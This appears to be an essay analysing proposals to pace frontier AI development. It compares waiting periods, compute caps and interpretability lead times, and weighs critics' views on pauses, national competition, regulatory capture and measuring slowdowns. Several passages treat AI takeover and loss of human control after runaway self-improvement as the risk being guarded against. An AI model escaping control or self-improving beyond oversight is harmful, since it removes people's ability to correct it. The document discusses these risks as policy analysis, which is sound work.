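| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 2.4 times | 19 times |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 2.1 to 2.2 times | 11 to 13 times |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | about 1 year | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| Longest delay Amodei hoped for | 2 years | 1.25 times | 2 times |

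In the least favourable case, where the research takes ten years and the threshold is one year away, the 60-to-90-day wait would lower the required speed-up only from 10 times to between 7 and 8. None of the waiting periods would give researchers nearly enough time to develop the broad, dependable scan that Amodei described in 2025.

An extra 3.5 to 5 months matters more for modest tools. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours projects that should be useful within 6 to 18 months, and the extra time would cover most of the shortest ones. A delay of that length could determine whether a particular detector is ready for a particular model.

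Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but the company continued its research during it. Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later as a result, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Developers can move the date, so Premise 5 is false in principle, but Anthropic's known delays so far have probably moved it by days or weeks.

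### Whether the delays are too short

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he wants. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a six-month wait as one possible stopgap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests perhaps nine months.

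The AI Futures Project thinks even a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers aren't a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. His argument depends on a long lead time for alignment, which is as hard to estimate as the lead time for interpretability. But it gets some support from Nanda, who doubts that current interpretability methods will ever give strong assurance.

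The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where people lose control. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows down a little when he ought to stop the car. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

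Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, its benefits are great, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. He and Häggström therefore disagree partly about how likely disaster is and partly about whether one company's restraint would prevent it. A 14-day trial would do little to settle either question, but it would show whether the company can follow such a rule, and Lifland values it partly as practice.

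### National leads and regulatory capture

The American lead over China limits how long the United States could wait alone without being overtaken. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a lead of one or two years, but Westover puts the current lead at several months. A 60-to-90-day rule, which delays white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months, could use up most of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace.

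Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and can steal American methods. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The United States would then lose less of its lead by delaying, but nobody has measured how much less, and the effect would shrink as Chinese companies relied more on their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

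Other critics distrust the people proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect the leading company's position. Karpf favours regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself. Some details of Amodei's plan count against the suspicion that he mainly wants to protect Anthropic. He opposes weakening companies' legal liability, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz supports all of these positions but objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while asking for a slowdown.

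Westover sees a different route to regulatory capture. Under one popular version of pacing, a company must halt development unless it can convince auditors that its model is safe. Amodei similarly wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. A reliable interpretability scan would help make that case, but the delay is meant to give researchers time to develop one. Strict auditors might hold a model back for years, and lenient ones would give approval that meant little. A fixed wait avoids the problem because a company can comply without proving anything about safety.

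Some also fear slowing down too much. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period without funding, from which the field might not recover. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers the risk of never restarting low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology they expect to be so valuable. The argument about investors applies mainly to a full stop, since companies could keep selling their models and training new ones under Amodei's waiting period.

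### What pacing still needs from forecasts

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the ability to evaluate its risks. A regulator could restrain development without a precise forecast of when AI will become dangerous. For example, a 60-day waiting period works the same way whether powerful AI is due in 2027 or 2037, and a regulator could impose one without estimating how much lead time interpretability research needs.

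A regulator who wants to slow AI progress to a particular speed needs to know how fast AI would improve without the rule. METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times. Returning to the old pace would mean cutting the current rate by 23 percent if the speed-up is 1.3 times, or by 67 percent if it is 3 times.

Forecast dates are an even less reliable baseline. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model so that AI's judgement about the real value of research improves more slowly than its other research skills. With no pacing, this change moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is at least four times the delay that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day wait. If such AI arrived later than forecast, the date alone would not show that the rule had worked.

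Regulators would instead have to measure whether progress had slowed. If a rule lengthened the doubling time of time horizons from 3.6 to 7.2 months, horizons after three months would be 1.3 times as long instead of 1.8 times. That difference would be easy to miss, because the uncertainty interval for a single model can span a factor of 12, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. After a year, horizons would be about 3 times as long with the rule and 10 times without it. That difference is easier to detect, but a year is a long time for a regulator to wait for feedback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues recommend a combined index with some private benchmarks, so that companies can't tune their models to all of it.

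The inputs to AI research may be easier to check than its outputs. Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. They would count any work that improved capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Interpretability research that helped developers train better models could therefore fall under the cap, so a strict rule might restrict some of the research it was meant to protect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would instead require companies to publish the code and outputs of their safety research, with limited exceptions. This avoids having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and discourages companies from passing off one as the other.

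Even a simple waiting period requires someone to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last. That comparison can use existing models, so it is far easier than predicting what models will do in two years. Choosing between a 60-day wait and a nine-month one still requires a rough idea of how fast AI is improving and how far behind the safety research is. But regulators could correct a bad choice, and Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait if the research fell further behind.
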